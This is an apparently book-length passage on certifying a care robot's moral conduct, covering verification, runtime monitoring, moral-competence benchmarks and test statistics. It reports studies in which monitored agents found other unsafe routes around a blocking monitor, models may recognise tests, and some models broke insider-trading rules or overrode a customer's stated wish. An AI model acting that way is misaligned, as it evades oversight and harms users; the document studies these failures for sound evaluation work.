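Dennis and colleagues also ran their hole scenario through PRISM, a widely used probabilistic checker. The first human never fell in, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. This was because of the robot's first move, not a fault in the engine. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The probability is exact for a grid on which each human has a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn, but it does not estimate the risk on a real pavement.

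When a model leaves some choices open, the answer also depends on who makes them. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* calculates the probability of success if the system always takes the actions most likely to succeed. This is a sensible way to learn what a design could achieve, but a certifier should normally ask for the worst case instead.

The method can also account for errors in perception, which an ordinary proof about rules ignores. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a 2024 framework for verifying a whole system, including the uncertainty of its deep-learning perception. Researchers have applied it to controllers for mobile robots and to a system that manages driver attention in partly automated cars. The speech recogniser misses one refusal in fifty, so if the robot calls after every miss, it overrides 2% of refusals, twice the class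 B limit. If the robot asks a second time before calling and the two errors are independent, the rate falls to 1 in 2,500. But the recogniser may well mishear a user with slurred speech both times.

### How far proof reaches into learned systems

These methods work best when someone can list the states and rules of the decision-making part, which is not possible for a large neural network. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* acknowledged in 2024 that formal verification of purely learned ethical behaviour might be beyond current abilities. It suggested a compromise in which robots that learn their users' values store what they learn as explicit rules and recheck those rules against standard scenarios whenever the rules change.

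Newer work mostly builds a simpler model of the learned agent and checks that model. *ProbGuard* (2025) records how a language-model agent behaves, groups the recorded situations into a manageable number of states and estimates the probability of moving from each state to the next. It uses this model to predict violations while the agent works, so that there is a chance to intervene beforehand. This adds less than 50 milliseconds for robots and about 100 for automated driving. *ProbGuard* also calculates how far the estimated probabilities may be from the true ones, given the amount of data, but this calculation does not cover situations unlike any in the recordings. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies probabilistic checking to the obligations of agents that learn from rewards, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

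*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found no system with a formal guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature approach. It reduced unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Using language models to translate rules into formal requirements is also risky, because a proof based on a mistranslated rule would look as convincing as any other. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of their translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although such translations usually have correct syntax.

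One of the reviewed studies tested a monitor on agents that carry out transactions for customers. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this result comes from a single study, and they rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very uncertain. Even so, a certifier should not accept the share of blocked actions as evidence of good conduct. For example, an enforcer might stop a care robot from phoning the wrong person, but the robot still fails its user if it never calls the right one.

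## Testing the moral behaviour of learned systems

An assessor has to judge a learned system mainly by putting it in morally demanding situations and seeing what it does. Suppose the care robot's maker releases a new version in which a language model makes the choices that the written rules leave open. When a user on the floor refuses to let the robot call for help but seems confused, the model decides whether to phone a nurse, ask again or wait.

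### Moral Turing tests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in 2000. In their *moral Turing test*, the judges discuss only morality, and the machine passes if they cannot tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so the three also suggested a *comparative moral Turing test*. The judges compare a machine's responses with a person's, and the machine fails if they pick it as the less moral of the two more often than they pick the person.

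Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried both ideas on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by the model. Without knowing who wrote which, they rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. But they could tell the two apart too often for the model to pass the original test. The researchers suggest the task may have been too simple, and that people trained in ethics could supply the human answers in a future test.

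Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson instead compare machines with experts. Ethicists and the machine choose between the same actions in the same dilemmas, and the machine does well if its choices match theirs. This suits a narrow task on which ethicists mostly agree, such as medication reminders. It is less useful in the case of the confused user, where two experienced nurses might disagree. A machine can also match the ethicists on every test case for reasons that will make it choose wrongly in the next one.

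Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to judging machines by how well they imitate people. A machine could pass by deceiving its judges or by reasoning badly, and copying people might keep it from doing as well as it could. Arnold and Scheutz would rather designers build machines that represent their norms explicitly, so that people can inspect how each decision was made. Engineers can follow this advice for the robot's emergency rules. Nobody can yet read a language model's norms this way, so a certifier has to test the robot's language model or refuse to certify it.

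These tests also mostly assess what a machine says about a case rather than what it does. A robot could explain well why a person's refusal deserves respect and still override it by making a phone call.

### Performance and competence

Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs for any reason, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose that in every test of the care robot, the actors playing competent users refuse help calmly and those playing confused users shout. A robot that had learned to respond only to loudness would get every case right, but in use it would override a competent user who shouted.

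In a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities set out how to test for competence. The first of the three obstacles they name is the *facsimile problem*, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Published dilemmas are therefore poor tests, because the training data probably includes them and the commentary on them. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes the remedy as new questions designed to prevent a model from guessing the expected answer.

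The second obstacle is that many considerations interact, and some that look important are not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to change relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario and see which changes affect the answer. They report that models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short open reply.

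Moral pluralism is the third obstacle. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so no single set of correct answers will work everywhere. May and co-authors suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint global effort. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without applying any of them consistently. A certifier can reduce the first difficulty by naming the operating domain and settling its norms in advance. This does not resolve the inconsistency, because a robot that respects refusals on some days and puts safety first on others does not reliably follow either policy.

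### What most evaluations leave out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases and 52 compared the models' judgements with reference answers. Only 28 checked whether judgements stayed consistent, and 10 checked whether they fell within a reasonable range. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

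With one possible exception, every paper also tested models on simplified cases. A typical case mentions only the facts that matter, describes them with words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a question that signals a moral choice. Snoswell and colleagues say that presenting cases this way does 99% of the work for the model. A robot in a kitchen has to pick out the relevant facts itself. For example, it may hear a television, a kettle and a woman muttering, and have to notice that she has stopped answering.

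*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much language models' moral performance depends on the way a dilemma is presented. In the first experiment, six models and some members of the public responded to 12 published dilemmas, and 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills, which included identifying the morally relevant facts and weighing them. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories in which the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts in these stories. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win only about 41% of comparisons with the human responses on that skill.

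The researchers picked the best of several human responses to each story, which made human performance look better than a typical person's. But they did this in both experiments, so it does not explain the reversal. The new stories contained more irrelevant detail and were also unfamiliar, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The models are now old, but the lesson for test design does not depend on them, because a test without irrelevant detail cannot show whether a system copes with it.

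Snoswell and colleagues also object to scoring models against a "ground truth", because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems. They would check whether a model behaves like a reasonable agent, which reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. Phoning a nurse or asking the confused user again after a few minutes might be acceptable, but leaving her on the floor overnight would not be. Their objection is weaker where a responsible body has already settled the norm. For example, the robot must call for help if a person has fallen and is unresponsive, so an assessor can mark its answer right or wrong.

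### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) is an attempt to score how models reason as well as what they decide. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which a model either advises someone or acts on its own. For each, moral philosophy experts wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid. The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 to +3. Another language model judges whether the reasoning meets each criterion, and the score rises with the weight of the good points made and the bad ones avoided.

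The researchers mainly scored the working that models write before they answer. On average, 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these figures match the scores it lists for each model.) Success in mathematics, coding or general reasoning did not predict a good score. For closed models, such as those from OpenAI, the researchers usually had only a summary of the working, which may have omitted points that were in the full working.

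These scores look poor, but experts did not get full marks either. Two groups of experts tried to write high-quality reasoning for 30 of the cases, and they averaged 0.53 and 0.55. It is unclear how good those averages are, because the paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 100 while its printed formula runs from −1 to 1. The experts earned just over half the available weight if the text is right, and about 77% if the formula is right.

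Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the benchmark in June and reached a conclusion much more favourable to the models. They point out that the philosophers had to write rubrics listing everything relevant to a case, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. When they gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%.

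Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but many criteria required one particular line of argument or combined several requirements. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this instruction and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The changes affected 44% of the criteria, and the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

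Both rewriters were among the 13 models scored, which is a reason for caution, although they gained no more than the others. The small models' results raise a bigger doubt. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar take such results as a sign that even small models know much of what matters in these dilemmas. The new criteria may also be so general that almost any sensible answer meets them, in which case the benchmark is now a poor measure of which model reasons better.

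The reanalysis shows that the original scores are weak evidence of poor moral reasoning. Lazar also co-wrote the critical survey and the study with buried facts, so he is not inclined to favour the models. But Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that a model may do well on them and still fail in messier settings. Snoswell and colleagues add that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict its conduct. A robot that can list twenty considerations about a fall still has to act on the right ones, so a certifier should put most weight on tests in which it acts.

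### Four measures of consistent conduct

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested the actions of nine language models in September without first deciding which actions were right. They gave the models three scripted jobs, each ending in a single decision. In one, a monitoring agent finds a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before legal review. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent at a financial company must decide whether to tell a customer what the data policy says or just send a link.

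Each job has a dilemma version, in which both options are defensible. The researchers wrote it in five wordings that keep every relevant fact the same, and at five levels of one relevant factor, such as the size of the spill. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also wrote clear versions, in which everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, and ran each of the 50 combinations 20 times. That makes 3,500 trials per job and 10,500 per model.

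The basic quantity is the *verdict rate*, the share of runs in which the model takes a particular action. Four measures use it or the results of the clear cases:

- **Stability, S = 1 − √(average of v/0.30).** Here v is the variance in the verdict rate between the five wordings at one level, after subtracting what chance would produce. Its largest possible value is 0.30. S is 1 if wording makes no difference.
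- **Monotonicity, M = N/T.** T adds up all the movements in the verdict rate from one level to the next, in either direction, and N is the net change from the lowest level to the highest. M is 1 if the rate never turns back. (The full formula ignores reversals small enough to be chance.)
- **Decisiveness, D = 1 − 4 × average of r(1 − r).** Here r is the verdict rate at one level, averaged over the wordings. D is 0 if the model's choices are coin flips at every level.
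- **Pareto viability, P = 2c − 1.** Here c is the share of clear cases in which the model picks the option that everyone prefers. Guessing gives a P of 0.

The overall score is C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), with P counted as 0 if it is negative. The overall score is 0 if any measure is 0.

A score can be computed by hand for a hypothetical example with the user who refuses a call and seems confused. The levels are 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes on the floor. The robot never phones a nurse at 1 or 5 minutes and always does at 30 and 60. At 15 minutes, it always phones under three of the five wordings and never under the other two, so the verdict rates are 0, 0, 0.6, 1 and 1. In the clear cases, the robot is right 95% of the time.

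At 15 minutes the variance between wordings is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²)/4 = 0.30, the maximum, and at the other levels it is 0. Chance accounts for only 0.0024 of it, so we ignore it here. The average of v/0.30 is 1/5, so S = 1 − √0.2 = 0.55. The rate rises by 1 in total and never falls, so M = 1. The average of r(1 − r) is 0.24/5 = 0.048, so D = 1 − 0.192 = 0.81. P = 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The overall score is (0.55 × 1 × 0.81 × 0.90)^(1/4), or about 0.80.

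That score is higher than the average of any model in the study. Yet once this user has been on the floor for 15 minutes, whether she gets a nurse depends entirely on how she phrases her refusal. An assessor should therefore look at the separate measures and the worst single level before the overall score.

### What the nine models did

The models' average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Scores for single jobs ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, and doing well on one job did not mean a model would do well on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the data policy. Changing only the wording also changed the verdict rate. The largest shift at a single level was 99 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the nine models had at least one shift of more than 50 points.

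The models failed in different ways. On the data policy, six of them scored below 0.20 for decisiveness, so the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive and almost always told the customer what the policy said. But it sometimes still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. GPT-5.4 handled every clear case in that job correctly but was erratic in the dilemma.

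Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models cannot yet be aligned with human values. Three scripted dilemmas are too few to support such a broad claim, and the researchers partly accept this when they call the scores an illustration of the method. They also didn't test people, whose choices in evenly balanced dilemmas may change with the wording too. But even if people do no better, a certifier has reason to worry. Two users in the same condition should not get different treatment because one says "leave me be" and the other says "don't ring anybody".

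A good score does not establish good conduct. Some models scored nearly 1 on the chemical spill case by making the same choice however much harm the leak threatened. A care robot that ignored every request for a drink after eight in the evening could be perfectly consistent. A good score also would not prove that a system acts for the right reasons, although a poor stability score shows that something irrelevant is affecting its choice. Libert and colleagues describe the measures as a minimum standard and warn that training a model to maximise its scores might make it rigid.

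Developers have since released newer models, whose scores may differ. Researchers are also adding structural tests, such as the test of *transitivity* proposed in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026). A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness should also rank honesty above politeness. A maker would have to test its own version in any case, because none of these models was making decisions in a care robot.

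### A test procedure for the care robot

The assessor should start by sampling situations from the operating domain rather than from philosophy books. With the users' consent, these would come from pilot homes, carers' diaries and incident reports. Each test should include the uneventful period before an incident as well as the incident itself, such as the hour before a user falls, so that the robot has to notice for itself that something is wrong. Some situations should allow the robot to find out more, for example by asking the user what day it is, so that the assessor can see whether it does.

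Next, the people who wrote the requirements decide which details matter. They should do this before testing starts, or they will be tempted to explain away awkward results. Testers then vary the details that matter separately from those that don't. For a user who has fallen and refuses a call, the plan might include these changes:

| Change to the situation | Should it affect the robot's response? |
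|---|---|
| She says "leave me be" instead of "don't ring anybody" | No |
| The television is on | No |
| She has a strong regional accent | No |
| She stops answering | Yes: call for help |
| She cannot say where she is | Yes: phone a nurse or ask again |
| She has been on the floor for an hour, not a minute | Perhaps, but longer should never make help less likely |

People will disagree about whether some details should matter. A daughter may think her mother's age should count for something, and her mother may find that insulting. The panel has to decide whether such a detail matters or keep it constant in the tests. It should also check that wordings treated as equivalent really are, because "I'm fine" and "I don't want anyone to see me like this" are both refusals but may tell a carer different things.

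Testers should combine the changes, as Libert and colleagues did with their 25 combinations, instead of trying each only once. A robot might handle an accent well in a quiet room but badly with the television on. Testers should also keep the scenarios secret. In a separate experiment based on a published story about insider trading, three models never broke the law in 27,000 trials with altered details. Libert and colleagues could not tell whether those models had sound dispositions or had learned to recognise the story. Even if the scenario is new, a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that monitoring after release has to address.

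The test must cover the whole robot as the maker will sell it, including its instructions, tools, rule enforcer, microphone and speech recogniser. Even settings that look minor can greatly change its behaviour, such as *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of words. In the insider-trading experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Changing details such as names, tools and wording moved the rate for Llama 3.3 between 0% and 88.7%. A typed test of the language model alone would miss errors that begin with a misheard word, so at least some trials should be held in a furnished flat, with actors who mumble, slur their words and change their minds.

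### Human and automated scorers

Many moral errors can be detected without fine judgement. If a user competently refused and the robot phoned anyway, the call log is enough to detect the error. Libert and colleagues chose single decisions partly because a simple program can find them in the record. But people have to judge whether the user was competent to refuse, whether the robot's explanation misled her, or whether an interruption was needless.

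Several people should score each such case independently, without knowing which version of the robot they are watching. The scorers should include older people and carers as well as ethicists. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, public judges rated professional philosophers no better than members of the public. Scorers should also see what the robot did before they read its explanation, since a fluent explanation can make a bad decision look wise.

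How the assessor asks the question affects how much the scorers agree. Kilov and colleagues asked which of two responses was better, and on average about 73% of raters sided with the majority. That is only about nine points above the 64% expected if eight people chose by tossing coins. The experts who checked MoReBench's scoring answered a narrow yes-or-no question about each criterion. They reached a kappa of 0.75, meaning their agreement was three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect. A specific question such as "Did the robot repeat its question before phoning?" is therefore a better item on a score sheet than "Did the robot behave well?"

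The assessor should record any disagreement that remains among the scorers. Suppose five people score how the robot handled 1,000 refusals. They all agree that it wrongly overrode the refusal in 6 cases, and they disagree about another 8. If the assessor counts only the unanimous cases, the error rate is 0.6%, within the class B limit of 1%. If the disputed cases count too, the rate is 1.4% and the robot fails. A majority vote would hide this disagreement. The assessor should examine the 8 cases to find out whether the scorers were careless or the requirement was unclear. If the requirement was unclear, the people who wrote it have to clarify it before anyone can say whether the robot meets it.

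People cannot score a hundred thousand recordings, so makers will want a language model to do it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns that without trusted answers to check against, this is like "having the students mark each other's homework". The model needs no trusted answers if it checks only whether the robot's response changes when nothing relevant has changed, but this check cannot detect a robot that is consistently wrong. For other judgements, people must first label a sample so that the assessor can compare the model's labels with theirs.

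Overall agreement is a misleading way to make that comparison. If 10 of 1,000 recordings contain a moral error, a scorer that never reports one agrees with people 99% of the time. A scorer that catches most errors can still overstate their number. If it catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 good recordings, about 20, it reports 28 errors, nearly three times the true number. Statisticians can correct for these mistakes if they know how often the scorer makes them, which is another reason to have people label a sample.

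An automated scorer is good enough if it meets these conditions on recordings from the operating domain:

- It agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.
- It reaches this level for each class of error and each group of users separately. The MoReBench researchers did something similar when they rated possible judges by their worst result across three models and two kinds of scenario.
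- It misses so few errors that the robot would still be within its limit if the missed ones were added.
- The assessor repeats the check whenever anyone updates the scorer or the robot.

Even then, people should review every serious error the judge flags and a random sample of the recordings it passes. MoReBench's judge scored about 76 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, when compared with one expert's labels. That may be adequate for ranking models, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a robot fails to call for help for more than 1 in 1,000 unresponsive people. Testers can check that from the call log instead.

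### Does a certificate need competence?

The main argument for requiring competence is that no test can include every situation the robot will meet. A robot that responds to the right considerations should also do well in new situations, but one that treats loudness as a sign of confusion will fail when someone is confused but quiet, or loud but not confused. Haas and colleagues argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They also think showing how and why a model responds as it does would help the public trust it.

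However, what the robot does can harm the people in the home, whatever its reasons. A driving examiner does not ask whether a candidate stopped at the crossing out of concern for pedestrians or fear of failing. Competence also has no accepted test. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define it differently and so reach different conclusions about the same technology. If competence also involves motivation and concern for others, as some philosophers hold, current models do not have it. May, who wants tests for competence, does not believe that any current AI system would pass them. A certifier who required competence today would have to refuse every learned system, including those that would leave fewer people lying on the floor.

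Driving examiners, however, rely on assumptions about human motives that do not hold for machines, so the comparison with the driving test is less reassuring than it looks. The best available substitute for those assumptions is tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details, which give some evidence about the considerations that affect a robot's choices without requiring anyone to settle what it understands.

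A certificate should therefore require reliable performance, with more evidence of competence the further the robot's work extends beyond the situations tested. A robot that only handles falls in private homes faces a limited range of situations, which testers can sample fairly thoroughly. If the maker also wants to sell it as a companion that advises users on anything from their medication to their wills, no sample will come close to covering the situations it could face. The certifier should then approve it only for handling falls, unless the maker has much better evidence of competence than anyone can now provide.

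## How many tests a certificate needs

Suppose an assessor stages 100 falls that leave the user unresponsive, and the care robot calls for help every time. This is weak evidence that the robot meets the class A limit of 1 missed call in 1,000. A robot that misses 1 in 100, ten times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. The assessor has to calculate how many tests would make it unlikely that such a robot passes them all.

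### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the robot's true error rate. The robot gets through one test without an error with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor sets p to the limit and finds the n at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Equally, n tests without an error suggest a rate no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30. For the illustrative limits in the care robot's record, the numbers are:

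| Error | Limit | Tests needed, with no errors | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: no call for an unresponsive fallen person | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| Class B: overriding a competent refusal | 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| Class C: needless interruption | 1 in 20 | 59 | 60 |

The formula is the same whatever the machine does. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gets the same 299 for software that stops a language-model agent's task early if the task looks likely to fail. The software must keep at least 99% of the runs that would have succeeded.

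Passing such a test gives 95% confidence, meaning that a robot at or over the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. People easily misread this as a 95% chance that the robot is within the limit. Lower confidence requires fewer tests. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing agents that learn from rewards, needs about 45 tests instead of the 59 needed at 95%.

The class A and B limits in the care robot's record also apply to each user group separately. If there are five groups, the assessor needs 2,995 class A tests for each, or 14,975 in all.

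### The risk to the public and the risk to the maker

Any such test can pass a robot that is over the limit, which is the public's risk, or fail one that is within it, which is the maker's risk. The zero-failure rule holds the public's risk to 5% but doesn't limit the maker's. A robot that overrides 1 refusal in 200, half the class B limit, gets through 299 tests without an error only 22% of the time (0.995^299 = 0.22).

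Allowing some errors helps, but the assessor then needs more tests to keep the public's risk at 5%. With three errors allowed, the smallest sufficient number is 773:

| Tests | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at the 1% limit | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

The maker can run more tests or build a better robot. A robot only slightly better than the limit needs a very large number of tests. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examines when a language-model agent can skip another agent's message without changing its answer. To pass, a setting had to show with 99.9% confidence that skipping changed at most 5% of answers. Five of the settings that failed had an observed rate below 5%, but they would have needed between 3,975 and 79,333 questions to pass.

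A test that fails most good robots is bad for the public too. If half of 100 robot designs were just over the class B limit and the other half were at 0.5%, the 299-test rule would pass two or three of the bad designs and about 11 of the good ones. Nearly a fifth of the certified designs would then be over the limit. With the 1,941-test plan, that share would fall to about 6%.

The assessor must also choose the plan before testing and count every attempt. A maker whose robot is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 299-test exam once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, each is allowed a 0.5% chance, and passing any one of them would require 528 tests without an error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*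 (Shen, 2026) uses the same correction when choosing among many possible thresholds at which a model should hand a question to a person.

### Tests that resemble each other

These numbers are valid only if the tests are independent, but testers usually write a scenario and then vary it. For example, 3,000 class A tests might consist of 150 scenarios with 20 variations each. If the robot cannot see behind a sofa in one scenario, it may fail all 20 variations, so the assessor learns little more from running all 20 than from running one.

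Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs in the same family are no more alike than runs from different families, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m runs per family, the assessor divides the number of runs by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3 (an assumed value), the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 448 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.67%, nearly seven times the class A limit. Adding more variations barely helps, because 150 families can never be equivalent to more than 150/0.3 = 500 independent runs. To reach the equivalent of 2,995 independent runs with 20 variations per family, the testers would need just over 1,000 families.

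A correlation of 0.3 is not a pessimistic assumption. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured correlations in seven collections of agent runs. Six were between 0.25 and 0.81, and the seventh, which had only 21 runs, showed no correlation. In one collection, 1,280 dialogues on 84 tasks gave as much information as 257 independent dialogues. In another, 520 computer sessions on 13 tasks gave as much as 30 independent sessions.

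Gan and colleagues also tested what happens when a certifier ignores the correlation. Their certificates concern how often an automated judge of agents is wrong. In a highly correlated collection of web tasks, a certificate that should have exceeded its error limit at most 5% of the time did so in 17.5% of resamples. On mildly correlated collections, it exceeded the limit no more than 5% of the time.

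They recommend repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the results and measuring how much the error rate varies between draws. This worked in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. It would not help with a zero-failure test, however, because every sample drawn from a record without failures also has none. The assessor also cannot estimate ρ from such a record, so they have to take it from earlier versions or similar robots, and should choose a value on the high side.

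Decisions within one run are even less independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step a language-model agent takes depends on the steps before it. An assessor should therefore count a whole episode from a fresh start as one test, even if the robot makes fifty choices in it. A robot that remembers its user from day to day never gets a fresh start in use, so some test episodes should begin with weeks of stored history.

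### Scorers that miss errors

A test without recorded errors may still contain some that the scorer overlooked. If the scorer catches 90% of missed calls, a robot at the class A limit produces a recorded error in only 0.09% of runs. The assessor then needs (1 − 0.0009)^n = 0.05, which gives 3,328 tests instead of 2,995. The 90% is an estimate, and if the scorer catches only 80%, the assessor needs 3,744 tests.

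False alarms matter as well, unless people check everything the scorer flags. Let *s* be the share of real errors that it flags and *f* the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 gives:

true error rate = (share of runs flagged − f) / (s − f)

The earlier scorer caught 8 of 10 errors and wrongly flagged 2% of good recordings, so it flagged 28 recordings in 1,000. The formula gives (0.028 − 0.02)/(0.8 − 0.02), or about 1%, which is correct. But if f were 2.8% instead of 2%, the same 28 flags would imply no errors at all. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

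Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the human-labelled sample used to estimate s and f. They also show how to divide a fixed labelling budget between good and bad cases to shorten the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together. Reusing one labelled sample for several models also assumes that the scorer is equally accurate on all of them. But a new version of the care robot may make kinds of error that the scorer has never been tested on.

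If a scorer misses every failure, no correction can recover the true failure rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation had failed flagged none of 100 conversations, in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3%. A language model had identified many such problems, but the check did not use its scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. An assessor could detect a fault like this by adding known errors to the recordings before trusting a count of zero.

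### Harms too rare to wait for

For the gravest harms, the number of tests required soon becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of doing so without a death, for the same reason that a good care robot usually fails the 299-test exam.

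Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If they are 20% safer, the fleet would need to drive over 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence. If they are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Human driving also changes in the meantime. The American traffic death rate, for example, fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

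More frequent harms require less test driving. The zero-failure distance was 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety for deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. They suggest adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

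The care robot has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the earlier illustration, each user competently refused help once a month and had an unresponsive fall once in ten years. A pilot in 100 homes would record 299 refusals in three months but would take 300 years to record 2,995 unresponsive falls. Testers would therefore have to stage or simulate nearly all the class A tests, and then show that an actor lying still on a studio floor is as hard to detect as a real casualty in a cluttered bedroom.

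### Ways to need fewer tests

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by proving that the machine behaves acceptably in some situations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion takes 3 billion tests by sampling alone, but that testers need to sample only the situations a proof doesn't cover. Suppose engineers prove that the care robot cannot miss a call in 90% of unresponsive falls. The error rate in the other 10% could then be as high as 1 in 100 without breaking the class A limit, so 299 tests from that part would replace the 2,995 otherwise needed. This assumes that the proof's model matches the real robot and that the uncovered share is 10%.

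*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting the results to compensate. Suppose 1 unresponsive fall in 100 happens behind the sofa. The assessor stages 500 falls there, of which the robot misses 40, and 500 elsewhere, of which it misses none. The miss rate behind the sofa is 8%, but such falls are 1% of the total, so the estimated overall miss rate is 0.08%. An ordinary sample of 1,000 falls would include only about ten behind the sofa and might not reveal the problem.

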